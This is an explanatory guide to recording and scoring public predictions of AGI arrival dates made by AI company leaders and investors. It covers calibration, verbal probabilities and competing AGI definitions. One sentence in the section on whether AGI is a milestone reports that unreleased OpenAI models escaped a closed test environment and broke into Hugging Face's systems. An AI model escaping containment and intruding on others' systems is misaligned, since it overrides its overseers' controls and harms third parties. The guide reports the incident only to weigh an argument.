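# How to Interpret and Score Predictions of AGI Dates by Companies and Investors

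## What a predicted AGI date is, and what it means to be well calibrated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The heads of the companies trying to build it, and some of their investors, often say publicly when they expect it. Some name a year, while others say only that it is close. Both are claims about an uncertain event, so anyone who has to act on them needs to know how much probability the speaker assigns to different years and how far to trust those probabilities.

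In June 2026 the business magazine Fortune compared several of these dates in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without models that can do things people cannot. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, expected AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. The article gives no AGI date for Elon Musk, only his forecast that money will stop being relevant at some point. The article is an updated version of one from September 2025, and the predictions in it are older than June 2026. Altman's words come from a 2025 interview. The link behind Amodei's date leads to a January 2025 news story whose headline has "shortly after 2027" rather than "by 2027".

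More recent statements mostly give earlier dates. In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that the model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. By late August he was giving the end of 2026 as the date, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). The same article reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors that AGI was already here for many tasks. A week later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a more cautious estimate of two to three years, down from three to five (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*).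 The dates ranged from the recent past to about 2030, and Altman's alone cover most of that range.

Governments, shareholders and employees act on these dates. Governments hear them directly from company leaders. In February 2026, Altman told technology and policy leaders in New Delhi that AI could soon do his job better than he does, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*. For shareholders, such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, according to a report in Fortune (2025), which added that many researchers regard them as marketing. Employees rely on the dates too, especially when they choose an employer or accept part of their pay in shares. The dates may even affect when AGI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the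 US research organisation RAND, points out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up the work.

### Builders, investors and outside forecasters

It matters who makes a prediction, because forecasters differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. People who work at AI companies have the advantage of seeing unreleased models and internal results, but they also use what they say to raise money and recruit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune that someone very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to work at one of these companies. Even sincere predictions from these companies therefore come from a group that selected itself partly for expecting AGI early.

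Investors often give no date, but their spending can be read as a forecast. Sarma and colleagues treat the more than $300 billion a year that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta put into AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast, and rate capital investment a highly robust signal. Their own caveats weaken that rating considerably. The firms that spend most are often the ones that predict the earliest dates, so their spending is not independent evidence for those dates. A firm may also spend because it fears a rival will reach AGI first, however likely it thinks AGI is. And while spending shows a belief in near-term progress, it gives little indication of whether a firm expects AGI in 2028 or 2034.

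Forecasters with no company to promote have predicted later dates than the leaders of the top laboratories, who were saying one to four years at the time of the review. The middle estimate for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Part of the gap between these forecasters and the laboratory leaders comes from differing definitions of AGI, and Metaculus sets a lower bar than many. Some of these forecasters also have a stake in AI, since researchers have careers in the field and some people who bet in prediction markets own shares in AI companies. But their stake is much smaller than that of the laboratory leaders.

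### From a date to a distribution

A probability forecast has an event, a deadline and a number, such as a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a named test by the end of 2028. "AGI by 2028" lacks the number, so the speaker might mean near certainty, even odds, or a one-in-five chance that seems worth preparing for. Some dated statements are targets rather than forecasts. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* describes OpenAI's aim of an AI "research intern" in 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028. A company can sensibly set such a target even if it sees only a 40% chance of meeting it.

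An arrival distribution describes what somebody believes more fully than a probability for a single deadline, because it spreads probability over all possible arrival dates, including "never". Here is an invented one, drawn up at the end of 2026.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
| 2030 | 8% | 41% |
| 2031 | 6% | 47% |
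| 2032 | 5% | 52% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 72% |
| 2041–2060 | 13% | 85% |
| After 2060, or never | 15% | 100% |

The modal date is the single most likely one, here 2028. (The row for 2033–2040 has a bigger number, but it covers eight years at 2.5% each.) The median date is the one by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, here 2032. The median is later than the mode because the forecast has a long tail of late dates and no chance of arrival before 2027. The forecast has no average date, because "never" has no year to include in the calculation.

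The gap between mode and median causes a lot of confusion. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully say both "my best guess is 2028" and "it probably won't be here by the end of 2028", because the cumulative probability by then is only 22%. A listener who takes the best guess to mean a 50% chance of AGI by that date more than doubles the speaker's probability.

Real statements usually give only one or two points on the probability curve. The unsigned summary in Frontier Voices' *Predictions* puts Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, at 50/50 for AGI by 2028, which is a median. It puts Amodei at 90% within ten years, with a "hunch" that one to two years may be enough. The hunch sounds like a mode, and very different curves fit it. If he puts 60% on the first two years, his median is less than two years away. If he puts 25% on the first two years and spreads another 65 points evenly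 over the following eight, each of the first two years is still likelier than any later one, and he still reaches 90% by year ten, but his median is about five years away. Someone planning a budget or a law would need to treat these as different forecasts.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of ten claims a 70% probability and seven come true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. The forecaster would look overconfident if only four came true, and underconfident if all ten did. People tend to forget that underconfidence is also miscalibration.

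Sharpness is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, whether or not it proves right. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% to each of ten claims, and seven come true. A second gives 100% to those seven and 0% to the other three. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more useful because those forecasts distinguish the true claims from the false ones. A third gives 95% to all ten, which is sharper than 70% but badly calibrated. For AGI dates, "2028 or 2029" is a sharper forecast than "some time this century". Company heads tend to make sharp forecasts, and audiences can easily mistake sharpness for knowledge. Scoring rules, the formulas for grading forecasts against outcomes, can reward both calibration and sharpness.

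Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and measuring it takes a fairly large set. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten claims at 70% confidence has only about a 27% chance of getting exactly seven right, and about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer. A forecaster whose "70%" claims are really coin flips has about a 17% chance of getting seven or more right. Ten claims are barely enough to distinguish the two forecasters, but a hundred are enough, because the second would have only about a four in 100,000 chance of getting 70 or more right.

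These figures assume that the claims are independent, but claims about AI seldom are. Ten predictions that all rest on a belief in fast progress will tend to come true or fail together, so they carry less information than ten unrelated ones. There are also few predictions to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that logs prominent public predictions about AI, listed twelve in August 2026 and had settled five. Five settled predictions from at least four people are far too few to measure anyone's calibration.

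### Why one arrival cannot settle it

AGI will arrive at most once, and a single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose one executive gave a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, another gave 10%, and it arrives in 2028. The first executive's forecast scores better, and the result is some evidence for the view of the world behind it. But the first executive may still be poorly calibrated and the second well calibrated, because about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen.

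Splitting a forecast into separate claims does not make its calibration easier to test. The distribution in the table contains many claims (22% by the end of 2028, 41% by the end of 2030, and so on), but the date AGI arrives settles all of them. Collecting forecasts from more people does not help either. If fifty chief executives each give a 70% chance of AGI by 2030, the share of their forecasts that come true will be either 0% or 100%, and neither is close to 70%.

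The RAND review's chapter on how far anyone can validate AGI forecasts gives three reasons why nobody can yet measure calibration on AGI itself, and they are not equally strong. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

First, there are no resolved cases. AGI had not occurred when Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026, and most of the older predictions were informal and about fuzzy targets that nobody tracked. This is the most serious of the three problems, and if anything the review understates it. AGI's arrival would supply only one case, which might itself be disputed, but the review reads as though the problem were that AGI has not arrived yet. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman left it to users to decide whether OpenAI's new model qualified as AGI, and at the same briefing called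 AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

The second reason is that skill at short-term forecasting may not transfer to AGI dates. A forecaster may be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass 90% on a given test by a given year, and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved, but that does not guarantee that its AGI forecasts are well calibrated. The review also cites a tournament in which superforecasters (people selected for a record of accurate forecasts) and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. This is limited evidence against transfer. At least one group must have been some way off, but it is unclear which, and short-term skill may still transfer quite well for some people. These doubts seem a reason to discount a short-term record, but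 not to ignore it, because there is no better evidence.

The third is the split between subject knowledge and forecasting skill. AI researchers have subject knowledge, superforecasters have forecasting skill, and the review finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. Company heads have more inside knowledge than almost anyone, but most have no measured forecasting skill. Their knowledge may matter more than forecasting skill when they predict the next model release, which they can partly see already. That is much less clear for an event several years away.

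The review therefore rates specific timeline predictions "low" as a signal and the general shift towards earlier dates "high". These ratings reflect the signals' consistency and independence, not their accuracy. The review advises treating particular years as tentative and preparing for a range of scenarios, and it considers the difference between 2027 and 2030 to be of limited operational importance. That may well be right for a defence planner, but those three years matter a great deal to an employee deciding whether to wait for shares to vest, or a fund deciding whether to buy them. Both have to learn what they can from the available predictions.

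### The order of work

Hassabis's October 2026 statement illustrates the steps. A scorer first records who made the claim, on what day, in what words, and what the speaker meant by AGI. The scorer then converts the claim into probabilities. "Two to three years" points to October 2028 to October 2029, but the scorer still has to decide how much probability Hassabis puts on AGI arriving by October 2029, and write that decision down.

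The next step is to work out, before the results come in, what would count against the forecast. If the conversion gives an 80% chance of AGI by October 2029, there is a one-in-five chance of reaching that month without it, so that outcome would count against the forecast but be far from refuting it. If the conversion gives 50%, the same outcome is as likely as not. The step after that is to score the claim together with the speaker's other dated claims, because a single claim cannot show whether the speaker is well calibrated.

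An adjustment for the speaker's financial interest should come last. Many people make the mistake of starting with it. This is a mistake partly because a motive to exaggerate does not make a date wrong, and partly because the speaker's record may already reflect that motive. If financial interest has been making a speaker's predicted dates too early for years, the record will already show those dates as misses, and a reader who discounts a new date for both motive and record corrects for the same bias twice. When the speaker has little or no record, the adjustment has to rest on financial interest alone, which is much weaker evidence.

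## Recording what was said and what would count as AGI

A good record of a prediction lets a stranger score it years later without asking what the speaker meant. It needs ten entries: speaker and role, date, original source, exact words, event, resolution criterion, deadline, stated probability, conditions, and who judges the outcome. The resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the predicted event has happened. Writing this rule is most of the work, because company heads rarely supply one.

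### Filling in the record

The speaker's role matters because executives often speak only for themselves. Fried reported that Brockman was giving a personal view when he told reporters in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI. Recording that remark under "OpenAI" would mistake it for the company's position.

The date to record is the day the speaker said the words, which can be long before the date on the article. Altman made his "very surprised" remark, which looked towards 2030, to the German newspaper Die Welt, and Fortune (2025) carried it that September. About ten months later, he called AGI very close. A scorer who dated the first remark by Fortune's June 2026 article would place the two statements only weeks apart, making it look as if he had suddenly changed his mind.

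The scorer then copies the sentence from the earliest source in the original language, keeping every hedge, such as "could" or "I think". The scorer records an interpretation of the sentence in a separate entry, called the event, so that anyone who disagrees can check the original wording.

Deadlines are often ambiguous. Altman told Die Welt "by the end of this decade, by 2030", which one scorer might read as 31 December 2029 and another as 31 December 2030. That one-year difference is large for a five-year forecast. It seems fairest to take the later date, note the choice, and do the same for every speaker.

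If the speaker gave no probability, that entry stays empty. The scorer will eventually need an estimate, but it belongs in a separate column so that later readers don't mistake it for the speaker's. The record should also include any conditions on the forecast, but only those the speaker stated at the time. Otherwise a speaker could excuse any failed forecast by adding a condition afterwards. If somebody predicts AGI by 2029 "provided there is no war over Taiwan" and a war breaks out, the forecast is void and counts as neither a hit nor a miss.

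A correction gets its own dated entry, and the original entry stays. TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes a Forbes profile in which Altman said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Both remarks belong in the record, to be fair to Altman and to show how quickly he took the claim back.

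### What headlines leave out

Headlines have room for about a dozen words, and writers usually cut hedges and conditions first. Suppose an AI executive says, "AGI could come as early as 2028 if the supply of chips keeps growing." The executive thinks continued growth is 60% likely, and gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 25% chance if supply keeps growing and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5%, or 17%. Most readers of the headline "AGI will arrive by 2028, says AI chief" would infer a probability several times higher.

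Headlines can change the event being predicted as well as the strength of the claim. According to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, Altman thinks AI "will surpass human intelligence by 2030". His remark was only about models that do things people cannot. A model might design molecules that no chemist could and still be worse than a chemist at most of the job, so his prediction could come true while the headline was still false.

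TechRadar promised "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in the headline of an October 2025 article. Altman had described only a goal, and had said that OpenAI would "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". The headline writer dropped the word "goal" and restored "AGI", the term Altman was trying to avoid.

A headline can be close to one remark but far from another made at the same event. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes Brockman as saying "I think we're there", which is close to the headline. Fried quotes a more tentative remark from the briefing: "I think it might be about this model." Both remarks belong in the record, because a scorer who includes only one has already partly decided how confident Brockman was.

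### Altman's statement of August 2026

In late August 2026, TIME published Heath's interviews with OpenAI's leaders in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). One of Altman's statements there is more precise than most because it has an event, a firm deadline and a named speaker. According to the paraphrase in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), he expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system that it would call AGI. Other outlets gave noticeably different versions. In Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), Altman estimated that the company would declare AGI "achieved internally" by December. AInauten's *OpenAI Plans to Release Astra AGI System by the End Of 2026*, a summary of a Geeky Gadgets article, turned the expectation into a plan to release a product.

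| Account | Reported claim | What must happen by 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| eWeek | Altman expects an internal system the company would call AGI | The system exists inside OpenAI |
| Latent Space | OpenAI will declare AGI achieved internally | OpenAI makes a declaration, perhaps only to its staff |
| AInauten | OpenAI plans to release a system it considers AGI | Customers can use the system |

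If OpenAI built the system in November, said nothing about it and released it the following spring, Altman would have been right on eWeek's version and wrong on the other two. The wording therefore has to come from the interview itself, and a scorer should check even a careful paraphrase like eWeek's against it. It matters, for example, whether Altman spoke of what he would call AGI or what the company would.

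The record, on eWeek's version, looks like this.

| Entry | Altman's statement |
|---|---|
| Speaker and role | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI |
| Date | On or before 26 August 2026, when TIME published the interview |
| Original source | Heath's interview in TIME |
| Words | Paraphrase: he expects that by the end of 2026 OpenAI will have, internally, something it would call AGI (replace with Altman's own sentence from TIME) |
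| Event | OpenAI has a system, released or not, that it would call AGI |
| Resolution criterion | None given; TIME cites the definition in OpenAI's charter |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 |
| Stated probability | None; "expects" |
| Conditions | None reported |
| Who decides | OpenAI |

The condition entry is empty, although eWeek reported that at the time of the interview OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it tested stronger safeguards. A long pause might well delay the system, but Altman knew of the pause when he gave the date, so it cannot excuse a later miss.

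The event and the judge are the hardest entries to work with. Outsiders cannot inspect an internal system, and the phrase "would call AGI" does not require OpenAI to call it that in public. OpenAI could report success in January 2027 without showing anyone the system. If it reported nothing, outsiders could not tell whether the system did not exist or the company had chosen not to announce it. The newsletter AInauten wrote, "OpenAI gets to decide when OpenAI has won." A prediction that the speaker can declare fulfilled carries much less information than one that someone else will judge, but it still carries some, because a false announcement would damage OpenAI's credibility with its staff and customers.

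Whether Altman's prediction came true depends on who judges it. Eight days after TIME published the interview, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman said he thought the company had reached AGI. If any senior executive's view is enough, the prediction came true on 3 September. If the company has to take a formal position, the briefing left the matter open. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account that Siegler quotes. If Altman is the judge, the prediction is hard to score because he dismissed the term the week after his forecast. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that, days before the release, he told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an irrelevant marketing term.

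A strict scorer would probably not count Brockman's briefing as a "yes", because the company left the verdict to others. A lenient scorer could reasonably count it, which is a good reason to settle the rule in August rather than in September.

### A version an outsider could resolve

OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, is the obvious source for a criterion. It defines AGI, in TIME's wording as eWeek relays it, as "highly autonomous systems capable of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is better than many because it concerns work that people already pay for and does not depend on a theory of intelligence. It still leaves several things for a scorer to settle.

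The word "most" needs a unit, which could be occupations, tasks or the money that employers spend on wages. "Economically valuable work" might or might not include physical work, and this choice alone can reverse the result. Suppose desk work accounts for 60% of wages and physical work for 40% (invented figures), and a system outperforms people on 80% of the desk work and none of the physical work. If both kinds count, the system outperforms people on 0.6 × 80%, or 48%, of work measured by wages, and narrowly misses AGI. If only desk work counts, the figure is 80% and the system passes. The charter has no exemption for physical work, so a scorer who applies it as written should count it.

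"Outperforming" seems to require better work than a person's, so a tie should not count. "Highly autonomous" can mean that the system gets the same written brief as a human professional and no help after that. With those choices made, an outsider's version might read:

> By 31 December 2026, OpenAI has a system that outperforms experienced professionals at more than half of paid work in the United States, weighted by wages and including physical work. Evaluators independent of OpenAI draw 400 tasks at random from all such paid work, using the same weighting. The system gets only the brief that a professional would get. Experts compare its work with an experienced professional's without knowing which is which. The claim is true if the system wins at least 220 of the 400 tasks in a report that the evaluators publish by 30 June 2027, and false otherwise.

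The threshold is 220 rather than 201 to allow for sampling error. With 400 tasks, a system whose true share is exactly half will often win 205 or 210 by luck. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of at least 220 wins, or 55%, is good evidence that the true share is above half. There are two dates because the system has to exist by the end of December, but evaluators need time to test it.

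Under this version, the claim would count as false even if the system existed, should nobody run such a test or OpenAI refuse access. That seems the right default for a claim that outsiders are meant to check, because the company is best placed to supply the evidence. But Altman never agreed to this rule, so a "false" here would not show that his own prediction failed. A scorer should therefore list the outsider's version as a separate claim and, if there is any chance of an answer, ask the speaker to accept it before the deadline.

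A much easier claim to check is that OpenAI will state on its own website, by 31 December 2026, that a named system is AGI. This measures what OpenAI is willing to say, which is closer to Altman's words, but it gives almost no evidence about what the system can do.

OpenAI's launch material for Astra would not settle whether the model meets the charter's definition of AGI. Fried reports that Astra laid out a circuit board, drafted a tax return and helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. These tasks are impressive and varied, but OpenAI chose them, so they can't show what share of all paid work Astra can do. OpenAI has its own test of economic work, but TechTrenches, a technology blog, points out that the launch materials did not include it. The omission proves little about Astra's ability, but it means OpenAI invited readers to judge whether Astra was AGI without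 giving them the figure closest to its own definition.

### Four definitions and one set of facts

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is one of several in use, and OpenAI itself has another. According to Constantin, the company defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". That definition doesn't mention work, so a system could meet it and still lack the reliability to do most jobs.

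Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person. This definition requires much more intellectual ability than the charter's, since most economically valuable work does not call for a Nobel Prize winner. It is less demanding about physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to outperform a plumber or a nurse. The dates Amodei gives for powerful AI are therefore not dates for AGI in the charter's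 sense, although news reports often list them side by side.

The definition of AGI had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, because their agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights until OpenAI declared AGI. Microsoft reportedly classed AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*. Accountants can measure profits already earned, but the reported wording concerns what a system is *capable* of generating, so someone would still have to judge a forecast. Profit is also an odd measure of intelligence, because a monopoly might let a mediocre system pass and a price war might make a brilliant one fail.

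In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was an improvement because the company making the claim would no longer have the final decision. But the announcement did not describe the test the panel would apply, so an outsider could not have predicted its verdict from the facts about a system.

The arrangement lasted six months. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone, and Brockman told reporters the same in September. As of late 2026, a declaration of AGI therefore doesn't affect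 the payments or the licence, and the panel has no declaration to verify for those purposes. A forecast written in late 2025 that "resolves when the panel verifies AGI" would have had no judge by the following spring, so a record that names a judge should also name a substitute.

A hypothetical case shows how far the definitions diverge. At the end of 2027, OpenAI has the system from the earlier example, which outperforms people on 80% of desk work but on no physical work. The system also surpasses leading scientists in most fields, works for weeks without help, and runs in millions of copies at twenty times human speed. It has earned $20 billion in profit and should earn about $30 billion a year from then on. OpenAI has not declared AGI.

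| Definition | Is it AGI? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, all paid work | No | 48% of work by wages |
| Charter, desk work only | Yes | 80% of work by wages |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Yes | Better than top scientists in most fields; needs no body |
| Profit threshold, money earned | No | $20 billion so far |
| Profit threshold, capability | Arguably yes | Would pass $100 billion in under three years |
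| Expert panel, October 2025 terms | No verdict | OpenAI has made no declaration to verify |

The people in this example agree about the system but disagree about whether it is AGI. If one executive had predicted AGI in Amodei's sense by 2027, and another had predicted that AGI in the charter's sense would take longer, both would have been right. Scoring either prediction under the other's definition would introduce an error that careful handling of probabilities could not correct later.

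### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that meeting even a better definition of AGI would not mark a sudden change in how AI affects the world. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear test in 1945, which was a milestone because nobody watching could doubt that it had worked and because its importance followed directly from what the bomb could do. If AGI were that kind of event, they argue, people would not need to debate whether it had happened.

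They argue, roughly, that people care about AGI because of its expected effects on jobs, growth and safety, but a definition has to describe the system because its effects are not yet known on the day it appears. A system's abilities are also only loosely linked to its effects, because firms have to reorganise work, regulators have to respond and people have to learn new habits, all of which can take decades. So a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives a business or a government nothing to act on, and people can tell whether a system transformed the economy only by looking back. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the general claim that benefits and risks arrive "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

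The argument is strong against treating an AGI date as the date of an economic upheaval, but weaker as a claim that nothing important can happen before deployment. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that giving agents room to act in a test is already a kind of deployment, but this stretches the word and makes public release less important than their slogan suggests. The Microsoft agreement was a different kind of exception. While its AGI clause stood, a declaration of AGI could have had large financial consequences, but only because of the contract, and the two companies have since removed the clause.

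Forecasters can accept much of their case and predict dates for narrower thresholds instead of for AGI. Altman did this in October 2025, when he gave a date for an automated AI researcher rather than define AGI. The two most common thresholds are the automation of AI research and the replacement of remote workers, and people could observe either one.

A narrower term still needs a criterion, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set a September 2026 target for an "automated AI research intern". In August he said that Astra, then unreleased, was that intern, and Latent Space scored the target as met. TechRadar's writer had imagined the intern as something like ChatGPT with extra functions, which is very different from a skilled research assistant. Once again, the person who set the target also announced that the company had hit it. Pachocki may well be right, but outsiders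 had no agreed test to confirm it.

For AI research, a workable test would have outsiders set ten research goals, each with a fixed computing budget, such as halving the computing needed to train a model to a given score. The system would have to reach at least five of the goals without human ideas or corrections, and a second laboratory would have to reproduce the results. The threshold of five is arbitrary but easy to check, and people who think it too low can record a second claim with a threshold of eight.

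A prediction that AI will replace remote workers combines two claims. One is that a system *can* do the work, for instance that it completes at least half of 200 randomly chosen remote jobs to the client's satisfaction. The other is that employers *have* replaced people, for instance that spending on human contractors in named occupations has fallen to half its 2026 level. The first could come true years before the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a long gap, and they cite a relevant case. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what AI would look like up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it supports recording claims about ability and adoption in separate entries.

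Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption fits automated AI research less well than it fits any other threshold. The company that builds the system also uses it, so the first effects need not wait for other industries to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that their view applies even to self-improving AI, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system and improving its design won't remove them. Whether they are right depends on how much progress outside the laboratory speeds up when research inside it does. A dated threshold can establish when automated research began in the laboratory, but it can't settle that dispute.

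Narrower thresholds also give a scorer more claims to score. Someone who says "AGI by 2028" has made one claim, which may never resolve. If the same person also gives dates for the automation of research and remote work and for a fall in hiring, some of those predictions will resolve within a few years. They can come true or fail at different times, though they aren't independent. The speaker has to supply the dates, because a scorer who derives them from "AGI by 2028" is mostly testing their own idea of what AGI means.

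## Turning a loose statement into probabilities

When a prediction gives no probability, the scorer leaves that entry empty and puts an estimate beside it. The estimate depends on what words such as "could" and "likely" mean, and people disagree about their meanings more than they tend to realise.

### How people read words of probability

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

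Andrew and Michael Mauboussin found a similar spread when they surveyed about 1,700 people for the Harvard Business Review in 2018. Most respondents put a "real possibility" between about 20% and 80%. In an older experiment, 23 NATO officers largely agreed on what "better than even" meant but differed widely over most other phrases, probably because "even" implies 50%.

Company heads don't publish a scale that assigns probabilities to words like "likely", and even with such a scale, readers can misjudge the intended probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's sentences on people in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next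 to the word.

"Could" is especially hard to turn into a probability. In experiments that Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková published in 2013, people who saw a range of outcomes tended to use "can" for an extreme, rare one, but people who read such statements thought the outcome fairly probable. If the same holds for AI, an executive who says AGI could arrive by 2028 may mean that 2028 is the earliest plausible date, while the audience takes the statement as a forecast. The experiments weren't about AGI, so they can't show what a particular executive meant, but they do show that a scorer's own instinct about a phrase is a poor guide to how other people use it.

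### A generous and a strict reading

It is safest to write down two readings of each statement. The generous reading is the weakest claim the words would normally support, and the strict reading is the strongest. The figures below are a reasonable starting point, though another scorer might move some by ten points.

| Wording | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| AGI "could" or "might" arrive by 2028 | 5% by the end of 2028 | 40% by the end of 2028 |
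| "As early as 2028" | 5% by the end of 2028 | 25% by the end of 2028 |
| "Likely by 2028", "I expect it by 2028" | 55% by the end of 2028 | 85% by the end of 2028 |
| "Very surprised" if not by 2028 | 80% by the end of 2028 | 95% by the end of 2028 |
| "Within a few years", said at the end of 2026 | 50% by the end of 2033 | 85% by the end of 2029 |

"As early as" gets low probabilities because it introduces the earliest date in a forecast's range. Someone who says it may well have a median date in the mid-2030s. "Within a few years" specifies neither an exact deadline nor a probability, so its two readings are especially far apart.

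A scorer should carry both readings through every later step rather than average them. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI. Someone who had called AGI by then "likely" gave that outcome a probability of 45% on the generous reading and 15% on the strict one. The result counts against the forecast on both readings, but three times as heavily on the strict one. Someone who had said AGI "could" arrive by then gave the same outcome 95% or 60%, so the forecast didn't fail on either reading. The vagueness matters only when a conclusion holds on one reading but not the other, and the statement is then too vague to support that conclusion.

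The generous reading can score worse than the strict one. If AGI arrives in 2027, the strict reading scores better because it assigns more probability to that outcome. A scorer therefore has to fix both readings in advance and use the same pair for every speaker. Otherwise an executive can claim the strict reading after a success and the generous one after a failure.

### "A few thousand days"

Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay dated 23 September, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, is a higher bar than AGI. In the same sentence, Altman allows that it may take longer and says he is confident "we'll get there". Fox Business' article quotes the hedges, but its title, *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*, leaves them out.

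The unit makes the forecast sound precise, but the number of days is very loose.

| Days after 23 September 2024 | Date |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 |
| 5,000 | 2 June 2038 |
| 9,000 | 15 May 2049 |

Journalists interpreted Sam Altman's phrase "a few thousand days" differently. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, Morris (2024) converted 2,000 days into 5.5 years and 5,000 into nearly 14. The news site OODA Loop took the phrase to mean within the next decade, or about 3,650 days. Few people would use "a few thousand" for 2,000 or 9,000, but neither use is clearly wrong.

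"It is possible" adds a second uncertainty. A 5% chance of superintelligence by May 2049 would literally satisfy the words, but Altman's exclamation mark suggests a stronger claim. A sensible generous reading might be a 20% chance by June 2038, and a strict one 40% by December 2032. If 2032 ends without superintelligence, that outcome will have had a 60% probability under the strict reading and more than 80% under the generous one, so it won't refute the statement under either. Even in the summer of 2038, a defender could point out that the generous reading implied an 80% chance of no superintelligence by then.

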